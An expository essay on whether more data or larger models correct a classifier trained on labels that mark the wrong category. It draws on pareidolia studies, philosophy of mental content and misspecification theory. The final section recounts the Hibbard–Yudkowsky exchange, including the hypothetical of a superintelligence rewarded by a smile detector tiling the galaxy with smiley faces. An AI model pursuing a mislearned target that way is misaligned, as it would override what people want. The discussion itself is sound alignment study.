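# Does scaling up a classifier trained on the wrong category fix it?

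## What a detector detects

A classifier is a computer program that assigns inputs to categories, such as emails to spam or not spam. Engineers often call it a detector when it has only two answers and one of them reports that something is present. To train a modern classifier, developers collect examples, label each with an answer, and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its outputs agree with the labels. This training produces a rule that fits the labels, which may mark out a different category from the one the developers had in mind. People who study artificial intelligence have long disagreed about whether more data, a larger program and more computing power would correct such an error. Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about it in 2006, using a detector of smiling faces as their example. Much of the disagreement depends on what it means to say that a system detects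 one thing rather than another.

### Training, threshold and test

Training starts from examples, each pairing an input, such as a photograph, with a training label of yes or no. The classifier is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, and it may have thousands or hundreds of billions of them. It gives each photograph a score *s* between 0 and 1.

A loss function then measures how far the score is from the label. A common choice, the cross-entropy loss, is −ln *s* when the label is yes and −ln(1 − *s*) when the label is no. If the label is yes, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.30, so confident disagreement with the label produces a large loss. For every parameter, the training program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the average loss over a batch of examples. It shifts each parameter slightly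 in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new batches many thousands of times. Because the loss depends only on the score and the label, it falls as the score approaches the label, even when the developers themselves would consider that label wrong.

Developers turn a classifier's score into an answer by choosing a threshold, and the classifier returns yes whenever the score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more of what they are looking for but also produces more false alarms. Recall is the share of items labeled yes that the classifier finds, and precision is the share of its yes answers that match the labels. Average precision summarizes the tradeoff between them in one number, roughly the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold changes.

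A classifier could reach a very low loss by memorising its training examples, so developers hold some examples back and test on those. A stronger check is to test on separate datasets. Google's *Face Detection*, which describes a face detector that Google offers to other companies, reports areas under the precision-recall curve of 0.84, 0.92 and 0.94 on three benchmarks distinct from the training set. Such tests help to catch memorisation, but they are much less useful for catching a badly chosen label, because the test answers usually come from the same labelling rule.

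In machine learning, scale refers to the amount of training data, the number of parameters, and the computing power used in training. More data constrain the rule the classifier learns at more points, more parameters allow a more complicated rule, and more computing power allows more rounds of adjustment. The three tend to grow together because the computing power needed to train a network rises roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of examples it processes.

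### Three categories where there seemed to be one

Suppose a firm wants a camera to detect whether a person is in a room, and hires annotators to label photographs. Searching each photograph for an elbow behind a monitor is slow, so the firm instead asks them whether a frontal face is visible. The annotators answer this question accurately, so they label people turned away from the camera "no" and posters of faces "yes."

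| Photograph | Person present? | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| Person facing the camera | yes | yes |
| Empty room | no | no |
| Person with their back turned | yes | no |
| Empty room with a poster of a face | no | yes |
| Person with their back turned, beside a poster | yes | yes |

The intended category is what the firm wants the classifier to pick out, which here is photographs with a person in the room. The training labels instead mark photographs with a frontal face. The learned category is the set of inputs for which the trained classifier returns yes. A conflict case is an input on which the training label and the intended category disagree, such as the photograph of a person whose back is turned or the one of an empty room with a poster. The last photograph in the table is not a conflict case, but only by luck, because its label is yes due to the poster rather than the person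 in the room.

Suppose the trained classifier returns yes for the poster in the empty room. This answer is correct by the training label and raises the firm's test score, but it is a false alarm by the intended category. It can't be wrong by the learned category, which is just whatever the classifier returns yes for. However, someone can still describe the learned category incorrectly. A salesman who calls the product a person detector is making a false claim about that category, because it includes the poster.

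The learned category need not match the labels either. The classifier might miss faces in poor light, or return yes for a clock with two screws above the hands. The labelling instructions don't show which category it learned, so one has to run it on photographs and check the results.

Something close to the firm's situation can arise even when every label is correct. Google's detector needs visible landmarks such as eyes, noses and mouths, and it may miss faces that look away from the camera. Google also warns that the detector is not designed for estimating the size of a crowd. These limits are modest for finding faces. But if a buyer used the detector as an occupancy sensor, it could miss anyone facing away from the camera, and the buyer could not learn from the published recall figures how often that would happen.

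### Portraits, dolls and clouds

The three categories separate cleanly on backs and posters. They do so less cleanly on stranger inputs.

A painted portrait seems easy to classify, since no person is in the room and a frontal face is visible. A screen showing a colleague on a live call is harder. A firm that wants to turn the heating down should count the room as empty, but a firm that wants to know whether a meeting is under way should not. The firms may not have thought about this case before it came up, so the intended category can have gaps too. With a doll, the labels are less clear than the intended category. No person is there, but without an instruction about dolls, some annotators will label the doll's face as a face and others won't.

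Most people can easily see a face in a cloud but would hesitate to record that "a face is visible". That phrase covers two judgements, that the picture contains the arrangement of a face and that the face belongs to somebody. The trained classifier, at a fixed threshold, returns a single answer for every photograph, including kinds that nobody considered when writing the instructions.

Face pareidolia is seeing faces in things such as clouds, stains and sockets. In *Seeing Faces in Things*, Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024) measured how prone a trained detector is to it. They searched LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion image–text pairs from the web, with phrases such as "accidental faces", removed pictures with real human or animal faces, and drew boxes around the illusory faces in about five thousand images. They judged 69% of the faces easy to spot. About a quarter looked human,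 and about a fifth looked like animals.

They used RetinaFace, a leading face detector trained on WIDER FACE, a standard benchmark with 393,703 human faces in 32,203 images. They ran it with two networks, MobileNet and the larger ResNet50. It mostly failed to detect the illusory faces. Average precision was 7.9% with MobileNet and 2.8% with ResNet50, and further training on human faces raised these only to 9.8% and 3.6%. To estimate an upper bound, they trained the same detectors on 70% of the pareidolic images and tested them on the rest, which gave 33.9% and 27.1%.

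Hamilton and colleagues then changed the training data and kept the method the same. Blurring the human photographs, adding noise or fog to them, or filtering them helped slightly at best. Adding animal faces, from a collection that covers 334 species, raised average precision to 16.7% with MobileNet and 15.4% with ResNet50, although none of the added pictures showed an illusory face. With ResNet50, the score rose more than fourfold and closed half the gap to the detectors trained on pareidolia, while with MobileNet it rose by 70% and closed under a third. These results are less even than the researchers' description of roughly a doubling that closes around half the gap.

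Their evolutionary explanation is that animal faces vary far more than human ones, and an ancestor who could spot a watching predator, or tell where prey was looking, had an advantage. A detector broad enough for all those faces will also respond to some sockets and coffee stains. The experiment supports the claim about breadth, since training on a wider set of faces extends the learned category to things that no label mentioned. It can't show that face detection in people evolved this way.

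Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, explain pareidolia differently. They trained five networks of the same design on different combinations of tasks, none of which included illusory faces. Only the network that had learned both to identify individual people and to categorize objects relied on face-like features such as eyes when it classified pareidolic pictures as faces. They attribute pareidolia to the combination of face identification and general object recognition. Both explanations could be partly right, and in both the learned category depends on what the system had to distinguish during training.

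The two networks in RetinaFace differ in design as well as size, so comparing them shows very little about the effect of scale. The larger network detected fewer illusory faces, which could mean that it fit its human-face labels more closely. But it also scored lower after training on illusory faces, when a closer fit to the labels should have raised its score.

Hamilton and colleagues also modeled why some random patterns produce more accidental faces than others. In one model, features such as eyes and mouths appear at random in an image at a rate λ per unit of area. A face needs exactly one feature of the right kind in each of four places (two eyes, a nose, a mouth) and none of the three wrong kinds there. The probability of one right feature is λe^(−λ) and that of no wrong ones is e^(−3λ), so the probability for all four places is λ⁴e^(−16λ). This is close to zero for both blank and crowded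 images, and it peaks at λ = 1/4. Human volunteers and the retrained detectors also found the most faces in random patterns of intermediate complexity. A detector on a camera that runs all day will therefore find accidental faces at some rate, and that rate will be much higher for some surfaces than for others.

People who see a face in a socket do not think that anyone is there. Brain recordings that Gupta and Dobs reanalysed are consistent with this. The response to an illusory face is most like the response to a real one about 165 milliseconds after the picture appears, and by 255 milliseconds it has moved towards the response to ordinary objects. Some newer systems do not separate seeing a face from judging it to be human. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, cropped the illusory faces out of 4,536 of the same images. RetinaFace detected a face in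 about 1% of the crops. The researchers then asked vision-language models to sort the crops into human, animal, cartoon, alien or other, and described every option except "other" as a kind of face. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL, two small open models from 2023 and 2024, answered "human" for roughly half of the faces that people had seen as something else.

The two models reached this result differently. LLaVA-1.5 gave the answer less often when the researchers shuffled pieces of the crop, and never for a patch of plain average colour, while Qwen2-VL gave it for every plain patch. When the researchers removed the descriptions and left only the five category names, both models answered "human" for about one crop in ten. The category detected by a system that is prompted in words therefore depends on the prompt as well as the training, so a firm that rewrites its prompt changes what its detector detects.

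### The frog and the fly

Philosophers of mind have argued over the same puzzle in animals. A frog darts out its tongue at any small, dark, moving object, which is usually a fly in a pond but may be a pellet in a laboratory. They disagree about whether the frog detects flies and mistakes the pellet for one, or detects small, dark, moving objects and makes no mistake.

Jerry Fodor showed that a brain signal can't simply mean whatever causes it, because then it could never be wrong. *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a signal in someone's head that dogs cause, and that a fox in bad light also causes. We want to say that the signal means *dog* and that the fox caused a mistake. But if the signal means whatever causes it, it means *dog or fox*, and there was no mistake. The same is true of every other apparent error. Fodor called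 this the disjunction problem, because logicians call an "or" statement a disjunction. If we apply the simple causal theory to the firm's camera, a yes means *face, or poster, or anything else that pushes the score over the threshold*. This is the category the camera learned, and no answer is ever incorrect when judged against it.

Fodor's solution still defines a signal's meaning by its causes, but ranks them. Foxes set off the *dog* signal only because dogs do, while dogs would set it off even if foxes did not, so the signal means *dog*. One of the Gifford Lectures discusses this proposal using cats, and notes that a picture of a cat can prompt the word "cat" as well as a cat can. Posters raise the same problem for the firm's detector, and the ranking does not solve it. A printed face and a living one set off the detector through the same pattern of light and dark, so if one stopped setting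 it off, the other would too. Fodor's ranking requires one-way dependence, which is missing here, and if any cause is basic, it is the pattern.

Others look to the signal's history. Fred Dretske proposed that a signal represents what it has the function of indicating, and that it can acquire this function through learning. While a teacher trains someone to recognize dogs, the function is still forming. Once training ends, a fox that sets off the signal causes an error. Fodor objected that a fox shown on the last day of training would also have set it off, so we could equally say that the pupil learned *dog or fox*. Appealing to what the teacher meant doesn't settle this, because a theory that is supposed to explain where meaning comes from can't assume the teacher's meaning.

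The firm is worse off than Dretske's pupil, whose training happened to leave out the problem cases. The firm's training set included posters labelled yes and turned backs labelled no, so its training history favours *frontal face, living or printed*. But the firm also has an advantage over the pupil, because an artefact's function may come from what its designer or user intends, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* allows. The firm can therefore say that the device is for finding people and that it fails when it detects a poster. This is a fair claim about the device's purpose, but it doesn't change any of the device's parameters.

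The same difficulty arises in natural selection, where there is no teacher. Fodor argued that if flies and small dark moving things always went together in the frog's pond, a mechanism for catching one would also catch the other, so its function could be described either way. The usual reply is that a trait is selected for the effects that helped the organism survive and reproduce. Hearts, for example, were selected for pumping, although they also thump. This reply is sound but incomplete, because both properties mattered to the frog's success. Its eye responded to something small, dark and moving, and its stomach received something nutritious.

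Karen Neander and Ruth Millikan choose different ends of that chain. Neander asks what the visual system was selected to respond to. A frog's eye can't detect nutrition, so it could not have been selected for detecting it, which leaves *small, dark, moving*. On her account, a frog with a damaged thalamus makes an error when it lunges at an experimenter's hand, but a frog that snaps at a pellet does not. In the camera's case, training rewarded the network for responding to the look of a frontal face in the photographs. Responding to the poster is therefore correct, while a positive response to a blank wall would be an error.

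For Millikan, what a signal means depends on the system that uses it. The frog's prey-catching system helped its ancestors survive only when the tongue landed on food, so the signal means *frog food*, and responding to the pellet is an error after all. If the camera controls the heating, and the firm keeps the product because it saves money when rooms are empty, a yes would come to mean *person here*, and a yes to the poster would be an error too. A newly trained network has no such history of use, so Millikan's answer could apply to it only later.

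Paul Pietroski objected to Millikan's view with an invented species, the kimu, who climb towards red things each morning because they like the sight, and so happen to avoid a predator, the snorf. On Millikan's theory, their inner state means *fewer snorf this way*. But the kimu would walk straight up to a red flag planted among the snorf. The firm could run the same experiment by putting a poster in an empty room. Predicting what the camera will do there requires Neander's description, whether or not the firm's heating bill supports Millikan's.

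According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus seems to be that none of the many proposed solutions to Fodor's objection is convincing. In *Disjunction and Distality*, Roche and Sober add that a good theory must also explain why a signal is about the thing out in the world rather than a nearer link in the causal chain. They call the demand to solve both problems at once "the hard problem". For the camera, the nearer links include a person, a face turned the right way, and a pattern of light on the sensor.

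The question is easier to answer for artefacts, because what they detect depends on what they are used for. The height of a column of mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and air pressure. The same tube can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge, and what counts as a wrong reading depends on which use it is put to. If the firm sold its network to a camera maker for focusing on faces, failing to detect a person with their back turned would no longer count as a miss.

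## Which errors scale removes and which it leaves

Suppose the firm uses its camera as a person detector and finds that it is often wrong. The firm could collect more photographs, switch to a larger network or train for longer. Whether any of these would help depends on where the errors come from, which is hard to tell from the wrong answers alone.

### Five sources of error

| Source of error | Example from the camera | More data | More parameters | More computing power |
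|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few examples (estimation error) | Only a handful of photographs show people in hats | Reduces it | Can raise or lower it | No direct effect |
| Model too simple for the rule (approximation error) | The network can represent a face at one angle only | No effect | Reduces it | No direct effect |
| Situations missing from the data | No photographs were taken at night | Helps only if the new photographs include nights | Unreliable | No effect |
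| Information missing from the input | Someone is sitting behind a pillar | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Labels that mark the wrong category | Annotators label turned backs "no" | No effect | No effect | No effect |

The training examples can be treated as a sample from an endless stream of photographs. A classifier's risk is its average loss over that stream, and the Bayes risk is the lowest risk any rule could reach. A network of a given design and size can represent only some rules, which statisticians call its family. Approximation error is the gap between the Bayes risk and the lowest risk within the family. Estimation error arises because training uses only the sample, and the rule that fits the sample best is rarely the one that would do best on the whole stream.

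Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, add optimization error, which is how far the training program stops short of the best fit to its sample. They show that, on average,

risk − Bayes risk ≤ approximation error + 2 × sampling gap + optimization error,

where the sampling gap is the largest difference, for any rule in the family, between its loss on the sample and its risk. Computing power acts directly on the optimization error alone. It can also pay for more examples or a larger network, but then the examples or the parameters do the work. On a fixed budget these compete. As *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) points out, anyone who spends more time on a closer fit may have to make up for it with fewer examples or a simpler family.

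If a larger network can represent everything that a smaller one can, its approximation error is never higher. Its estimation error doesn't necessarily rise, although the traditional worry is that it will, because a larger network has more ways to fit the accidents of its sample. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes this association between size and estimation error as common. Jiao and colleagues review guarantees that depend on the size of the parameters' values instead of the number of parameters, and these can still be informative when a network has more parameters than training examples.

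*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports an experiment on probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. The experiment varied both the number of labels and the size of the language model, using seven models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. With few labels, every probe was close to chance, an error of 50%. With many, the error levelled off near a floor that depended on the size of the model. The smallest model needed 8,200 labels to cover half the distance to its floor, and the largest needed only 240. Here larger models needed fewer labels, which is the opposite of the traditional worry. But these models had already learned from a great deal of text before the probes were trained, so the result doesn't show whether a larger network trained from nothing would also need fewer.

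In other tasks, a shortage of training examples matters far more than model size. *AeroZoo* (2026) tests a network that predicts the airflow around a car from the car's shape. With 200 or 400 training examples, adding parameters or computing power changed the test error by only a few percent, while each doubling of the examples lowered it by about 12%.

Missing situations are a separate problem. Risk is by definition an average over the stream of photographs, so a situation that never occurs in the stream has no weight in it. If the firm photographs its rooms only by day, two classifiers that differ only at night have exactly the same risk, and a million more daytime photographs won't show which is better. A larger network might happen to handle the night well, but its training would not have selected for that. Rare situations are easier to cover with more data. If one photograph in ten thousand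 shows someone in a wheelchair, a million photographs will contain about a hundred.

Even a perfect learner will make errors if the input lacks information it needs. Suppose that 100 photographs of an apparently empty room are identical, but in three of them someone is sitting behind the pillar. A classifier asked whether anyone is in the room must give identical photographs the same answer, so the best it can do is answer no every time and be wrong about three. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) measures this limit by the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the uncertainty about the right output Y that remains once the input X is known. In his formula for the loss, one term shrinks with more parameters and another with more data, but H(Y|X) stays the same. A second camera behind the pillar would reduce it by adding information to the input. Majumdar distinguishes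 missing context that someone could supply from questions that have no settled answer. Whether a doll's face counts as a face, when annotators disagree about it, is roughly a question of the second kind.

The risk, the Bayes risk and the gaps between them are all defined by the loss, so they measure agreement with the labels and can't be used to detect that the labels mark the wrong category. Adding photographs labelled by the same annotators doesn't correct the error, because the new photographs include more turned backs labelled "no."

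Errors from random label noise, by contrast, can average out. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) considers yes-or-no labels that flip at random with probability η, and a loss corrected for the flips. In the resulting guarantee, D noisy examples are equivalent to about D(1 − 2η)² clean ones. If a fifth of the labels flip, a million examples are equivalent to about 360,000 clean ones, so the firm could make up for the noise by collecting nearly three times as many. Collecting more examples would not make up for annotators who always label turned backs "no," because the new labels would repeat the same error.

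### Two meanings of "misspecified"

People use the word "misspecified" for two of these faults. Statisticians call a model misspecified when its family doesn't include the true rule. In discussions of artificial intelligence, people often call a target misspecified when the labels, or whatever else the system learns from, mark the wrong thing. A larger family can fix the first fault but not the second.

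Maximum likelihood, a common way of fitting a statistical model, chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The classical results about it assume that the truth lies somewhere in the family of distributions the model can represent. The standard result for when it doesn't comes from the econometrician Halbert White. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982), he asked whether the estimate still converges and whether its limit means anything. Robert Berk and Peter Huber had independently studied convergence, and Hirotugu Akaike had connected maximum likelihood with information theory. White treated these questions in one framework and concluded that the estimate "converges to a well defined limit."

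That limit is the member of the family closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the data come from a distribution *g* and the model proposes a distribution *f*, the divergence is

D(g‖f) = ∫ g(x) ln[g(x)/f(x)] dx.

The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the truth gives an observation to the probability that the model gives it, averaged over the data that actually occur. It is zero when *f* and *g* are the same and positive otherwise. For two bell curves of equal width σ whose centres are a distance *m* apart, it is *m*²/(2σ²). It isn't quite an ordinary distance, since swapping *f* and *g* usually changes it.

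Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, sketches why the estimate ends up there. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters θ that give the highest average of ln f(x|θ) over the sample. As the sample grows, the law of large numbers brings this average close to its expected value under *g*, which satisfies

E[ln f(X|θ)] = E[ln g(X)] − D(g‖f_θ).

The term E[ln g(X)] doesn't involve θ, so the parameters that maximize the left side minimize the divergence. The full theorem also needs a unique closest member and some technical conditions.

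The result carries over to classifiers because the cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the label, so minimizing it is a form of maximum likelihood estimation. However, neural networks have no unique best parameters, since swapping two internal units changes the parameters without changing any answer. Their training may also stop short of the best fit. For a network, the theorem is therefore a better guide to the target of training on ever more data than to the result of a particular run.

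In an example set of 1,000 photographs, 400 show a person facing the camera, 80 show a person turned away, 20 show an empty room with a poster of a face, and 500 show neither a person nor a face. Annotators label the 420 photographs with a frontal face "yes" and the rest "no." A very poor model with a single parameter gives every photograph the same score *s*. Its average loss is lowest, at about 0.68, when *s* = 0.42, the share of yes labels. Training on a million more photographs of the same kind would make the estimate of 0.42 more precise but leave the loss at about 0.68.

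A model family that gives one score to photographs with a frontal face and another to the rest can represent the rule the labels follow. Training moves these scores towards 1 and 0, so the loss approaches zero and the statistical fault disappears. The classifier now returns yes for all 20 posters and no for all 80 people with their backs turned.

The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book, explains that one stops asking for convergence to the truth and asks only for convergence to the best approximation to it. "Truth" here means *g*, the process that produced the data. A classifier's data include its labels, so if the firm's annotators follow the wrong rule, that rule is part of the truth in White's theorem.

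### More faces or a better model

It can be hard to tell whether a detector performs poorly because of its model family or because it was trained on too little data. Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues tried to separate these causes in *Do We Need More Training Data or Better Models for Object Detection?* (2012; longer version 2015). Neural networks soon replaced the detectors they studied, but those detectors were simple enough for the researchers to see what limited them.

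The detectors slid a window across an image and compared each patch with a template, which recorded edge directions in each small area. For the face experiments, the researchers used up to 900 photographs of faces from 13 viewpoints, 300 of them frontal, and 1,218 images without faces. They tested the detectors on a separate collection of everyday photographs.

They first found that extra examples could make a detector worse. Part of the cause was a setting that controls how closely the template fits the data, which has to change as the data grow. Even with that corrected, a single template trained on all the viewpoints did worse than one trained only on the frontal faces. It also made more errors on the training images, 900 against 470, even though its training loss was lower, 1.29 against 3.48. One template can't represent both a profile and a full face, and the compromise that minimized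 the loss was a blur that matched neither well. They used a different loss from the one in White's theorem, but the danger is similar. When a family of rules lacks the right one, the member with the lowest training loss may not make the fewest mistakes.

The obvious remedy is to use several templates, each for a different group of viewpoints. This raised average precision to 76% with 900 faces, but the gains mostly stopped at around ten templates with a hundred examples each. The researchers could not tell why from the curve alone. The edge patterns might not contain enough information for any model using them to do better, or the family of models might still be too limited.

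Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) settled this in *Do We Need More Training Data?* by giving the same data and edge patterns to other models. These detectors treat a face as an arrangement of smaller parts, so they can use what they learned about an eye in one face to recognize an eye in another. When the parts could appear only in arrangements seen during training, average precision reached 85%. When they could also appear in new arrangements, it reached 91%, with fewer than 200 training faces. The edge patterns therefore contained enough information for at least 91%, and the 76% limit came from the model family. By extrapolation, the separate templates would have needed about ten billion faces to catch up.

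The comparison between 85% and 91% also bears on missing situations. Zhu and colleagues found that a few face shapes were common and a great many were rare, so any finite collection will lack some of them. A detector that can recombine parts covers many of the missing shapes, which is why the table lists parameters as "unreliable" here rather than useless. The improvement came from the model's structure, since adding more templates also added parameters but stopped helping early.

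Modern networks are less limited in the functions they can represent. Jiao and colleagues cite the classical universal approximation theorems, which show that a network with enough units can match any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. The theorems don't establish how many units are enough, or whether training will find the right parameters. But they do mean that for most networks, increasing size can, at least in principle, remove errors caused by a model family that is too simple.

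The two versions of the study differ on what more data would do. In 2012 the researchers trained detectors for 11 kinds of object on about ten times the usual amount of data, saw every performance curve flatten, and concluded that none of their models would benefit greatly from more. In 2015 they plotted the same kind of curves against the logarithm of the number of examples, and most of the flattening disappeared. Performance was still rising, but so slowly that even the motorbike detector, which had the steepest curve, would need about a trillion examples to reach 95%. The later reading seems to me to describe the curves better, but on either reading an engineer with a limited budget would gain little from more data.

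None of these comparisons could have exposed a wrong target. The researchers told annotators labeling horse photographs to answer yes to a horse in a mirror and no if all the horses were toys. Someone counting the animals in front of a camera would want a different rule for mirrors. The worst and best horse detectors in the study both learned from labels based on these instructions, and a better model would only have followed the instructions more closely.

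### The limit

Let *R* be the share of inputs on which a classifier disagrees with the labels, and *d* the share of conflict cases. Because there are only two answers, where the classifier disagrees with the labels determines its error against the intended category.

On an ordinary input, the label is right, so a classifier that disagrees with the label makes a real mistake. On a conflict case the label is wrong, so a classifier that disagrees with it is right, and one that agrees with it makes a real mistake. Let *a* be the share of all inputs that are conflict cases on which the classifier disagrees with the label. It then makes *R* − *a* of its real mistakes on ordinary inputs and *d* − *a* on conflict cases, which gives

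intended error = R + d − 2a.

The overlap *a* lies between zero and the smaller of *R* and *d*. The intended error therefore ranges from |*d* − *R*|, when the overlap is as large as possible, to *d* + *R*, when there is none. As *R* tends to zero, both bounds approach *d*. A classifier that fits the labels perfectly is wrong on exactly the conflict cases, regardless of its size or the number of training examples.

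If the label errors are spread evenly across all inputs, a fraction *R* of the conflict cases will have one, so *a* = *Rd* and the intended error is *R* + *d* − 2*Rd*.

The 1,000 photographs contain 80 people turned away and 20 posters, so *d* is 10%. Suppose the firm trains three networks of increasing size, with label errors of 12%, 4% and 0.5%, spread evenly.

| Label error | Real mistakes on the 900 ordinary photographs | Real mistakes on the 100 conflict cases | Intended error |
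|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 108 | 88 | 19.6% |
| 4% | 36 | 96 | 13.2% |
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 99.5 | 10.4% |

The larger networks are clearly better for the firm overall. They almost halve the intended error, and false alarms in the 500 rooms with neither a person nor a face fall from 60 to two or three. But the error on the conflict cases rises from 88% to 99.5%. The smallest network detected about one in eight of the people with their backs turned, by luck, and the largest detects almost none. If the firm most needs to detect those people, perhaps because the heating goes off while they sit at their desks facing a window, the upgrade has made the product slightly worse for that purpose.

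The gain is also limited. Reducing label error from 12% to 4% removes 64 real mistakes per thousand photographs, and reducing it from 4% to 0.5% removes another 28. Eliminating the remaining label error would remove only four more, leaving 100.

Real errors don't fall evenly, so the formula with *Rd* is only a convenient middle case, but the limit holds for any pattern of errors. For example, a classifier with a label error of 0.5% always has an intended error between 9.5% and 10.5%.

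### Floors on a scaling curve

Researchers who plot error against scale often fit a formula with a constant called the irreducible error. This constant usually doesn't include *d*, because the test labels tend to follow the same rule as the training labels. The measured error can therefore fall to zero.

The constant does include error from missing information and random noise in the test answers. The aerodynamic data behind *AeroZoo* are noisy because each simulated flow is averaged over a limited time. *AeroZoo* notes that this noise is uncorrelated with any prediction made from the car's shape, so it adds the same amount to every model's expected squared error. The paper's fitted floor is 0.0309, with a range of 0.0247 to 0.0365, and the best measured error is 0.0393. Scores on some language model benchmarks similarly level off below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong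 answers attached, so *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) tries adding a maximum achievable accuracy to its formula.

Random errors in a test's answer key leave a visible floor in the measured error, even if the model's answers are more accurate than the key. If the key instead repeats the errors in the training labels, there is no floor, even when the model is wrong on every conflict case. An engineer who looks only at the error curve would worry about the noisy test and feel reassured by the test with the repeated errors.

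The constant is also hard to estimate. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares independent fits, each based on 128 training runs of models with 4 million to 34 million parameters. The fits agree well near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible error vary greatly. A firm therefore couldn't reliably estimate from a few small runs how much error would remain at full size, and the estimate would leave out the conflict cases anyway.

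### When the smaller model is right

In the table of three networks, a smaller label error always came with a smaller intended error, but this is not guaranteed. If the intended error is at the lower end of its range, |*d* − *R*|, and the label error is already below *d*, fitting the labels better increases the intended error.

Suppose the firm's first network is small and its input images are so blurred that it can detect a body but not a face. In effect, it has one score for photographs with a body and another for photographs without. Annotators gave a yes label to 400 of the 480 photographs with a body, so training moves that score towards 0.83. Of the 520 without a body, only the 20 posters have a yes label, so the other score moves towards 0.04. With a threshold of 0.5, the network returns yes for every person and no for every poster. Its label error is 10%, all on conflict cases, and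 its intended error is zero.

The firm then buys a larger network that can make out faces and fits the labels exactly. Its label error is 0% and its intended error is 10%. Its average loss is also lower, at zero compared with about 0.30 for the smaller one, so anyone choosing between the two by test results would wrongly pick the larger one.

White's theorem applies here, with an odd result. The small network can't represent the rule the labels follow, and the closest rule it can represent happens to be the one the firm wanted. More photographs won't change this, since they only bring the two scores nearer to 0.83 and 0.04. More parameters will, because they allow the network to tell a turned back from a face. This removes the limitation in the model that had been hiding the fault in the target.

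I chose the example so that the small network could not detect the distinction that the labels get wrong. A small network that could detect faces but not bodies would have an intended error of 10% from the start. Which case is more typical depends on whether a limited network can more easily represent the intended rule or the labels' rule, and experiments on label errors would have to determine that.

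*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) gives a general condition under which a similar reversal must occur, although it concerns extra information instead of extra parameters. The paper compares two ideal predictors of a proxy label, a simple one that uses a set of features *X* and a richer one that also uses a feature *Z*. The richer one predicts the proxy at least as well. But if, among cases with the same *X*, its predictions have zero or negative covariance with the true outcome, then the simple one has an equal or smaller average squared error on that outcome.

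They illustrate this with arrests as a proxy for crime and neighbourhood as the extra feature. Of two people with the same arrest record, the one in the more heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences but may be more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood can therefore improve predictions of arrests while worsening predictions of crime. They prove that more information generally helps with both if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise. You can't tell which case applies from a dataset with only proxy labels, because it doesn't record how the extra feature relates to the true outcome.

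## Correct examples that fit more than one category

Even if the firm's annotators labelled every photograph correctly, the camera could still learn the wrong category. Suppose they answer yes whenever a person is in the room, and the office lights are on exactly when someone is there. "Person present" and "lights on" then give the same answer for every photograph, so the labels can't separate them. The share of conflict cases is zero, and testing on more photographs from the same office would not reveal the error. If the camera has learned "lights on", the error will appear when someone leaves the lights on in an empty room. Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about an error of this kind.

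### The exchange over smiling faces

In a short 2001 article, *Super-Intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a way to make machines care about people. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as emotional values, so that human happiness would act as a reward. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat the ones that bring reward. Hibbard preferred this approach to rules of conduct such as Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics because he saw no way to resolve the ambiguities in such rules.

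Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, objected on a mailing list in May 2003 that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would also satisfy such a machine. He said the machine would seem to work until it could physically replace people with them. Hibbard (2003) replied the next day that this described a reflex, not a mind. He argued that an intelligent machine would model the world and connect happiness with family, food, freedom and friends, much as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into a rich set of values about its mother. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

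In 2004 Hibbard revised the design because he now thought a fixed recognizer was less safe in a changing world. One set of processes would keep learning to recognize people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when the people it currently recognized agreed with it. Another set would learn how to act, and would be rewarded for human happiness as recognized by the first set.

Yudkowsky still used the 2001 version as an example of technical failure in a draft book chapter he circulated in 2006. He asked whether the network would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling human face. If so, a superintelligence rewarded by that network might tile the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) replied on 5 June that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will be able to build recognition that is more accurate than a person's and "will certainly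 not be fooled" by such pictures. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a summary he posted the same year, he called the scenario contradictory because the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley from a face. He added that even simple networks can learn that difference.

In a message of 15 June 2006, Hibbard quoted at length an answer in which Yudkowsky concluded, "You cannot throw computing power at this problem." Yudkowsky had earlier compared the proposal with a story about a tank detector that learned to recognize the weather. He now wrote that even "a neural network the size of a planet" would have made the same mistake if it had learned from the same photographs. He agreed that a superintelligence could tell a molecular smiley from a smiling person, but asked whether it would put them in different categories.

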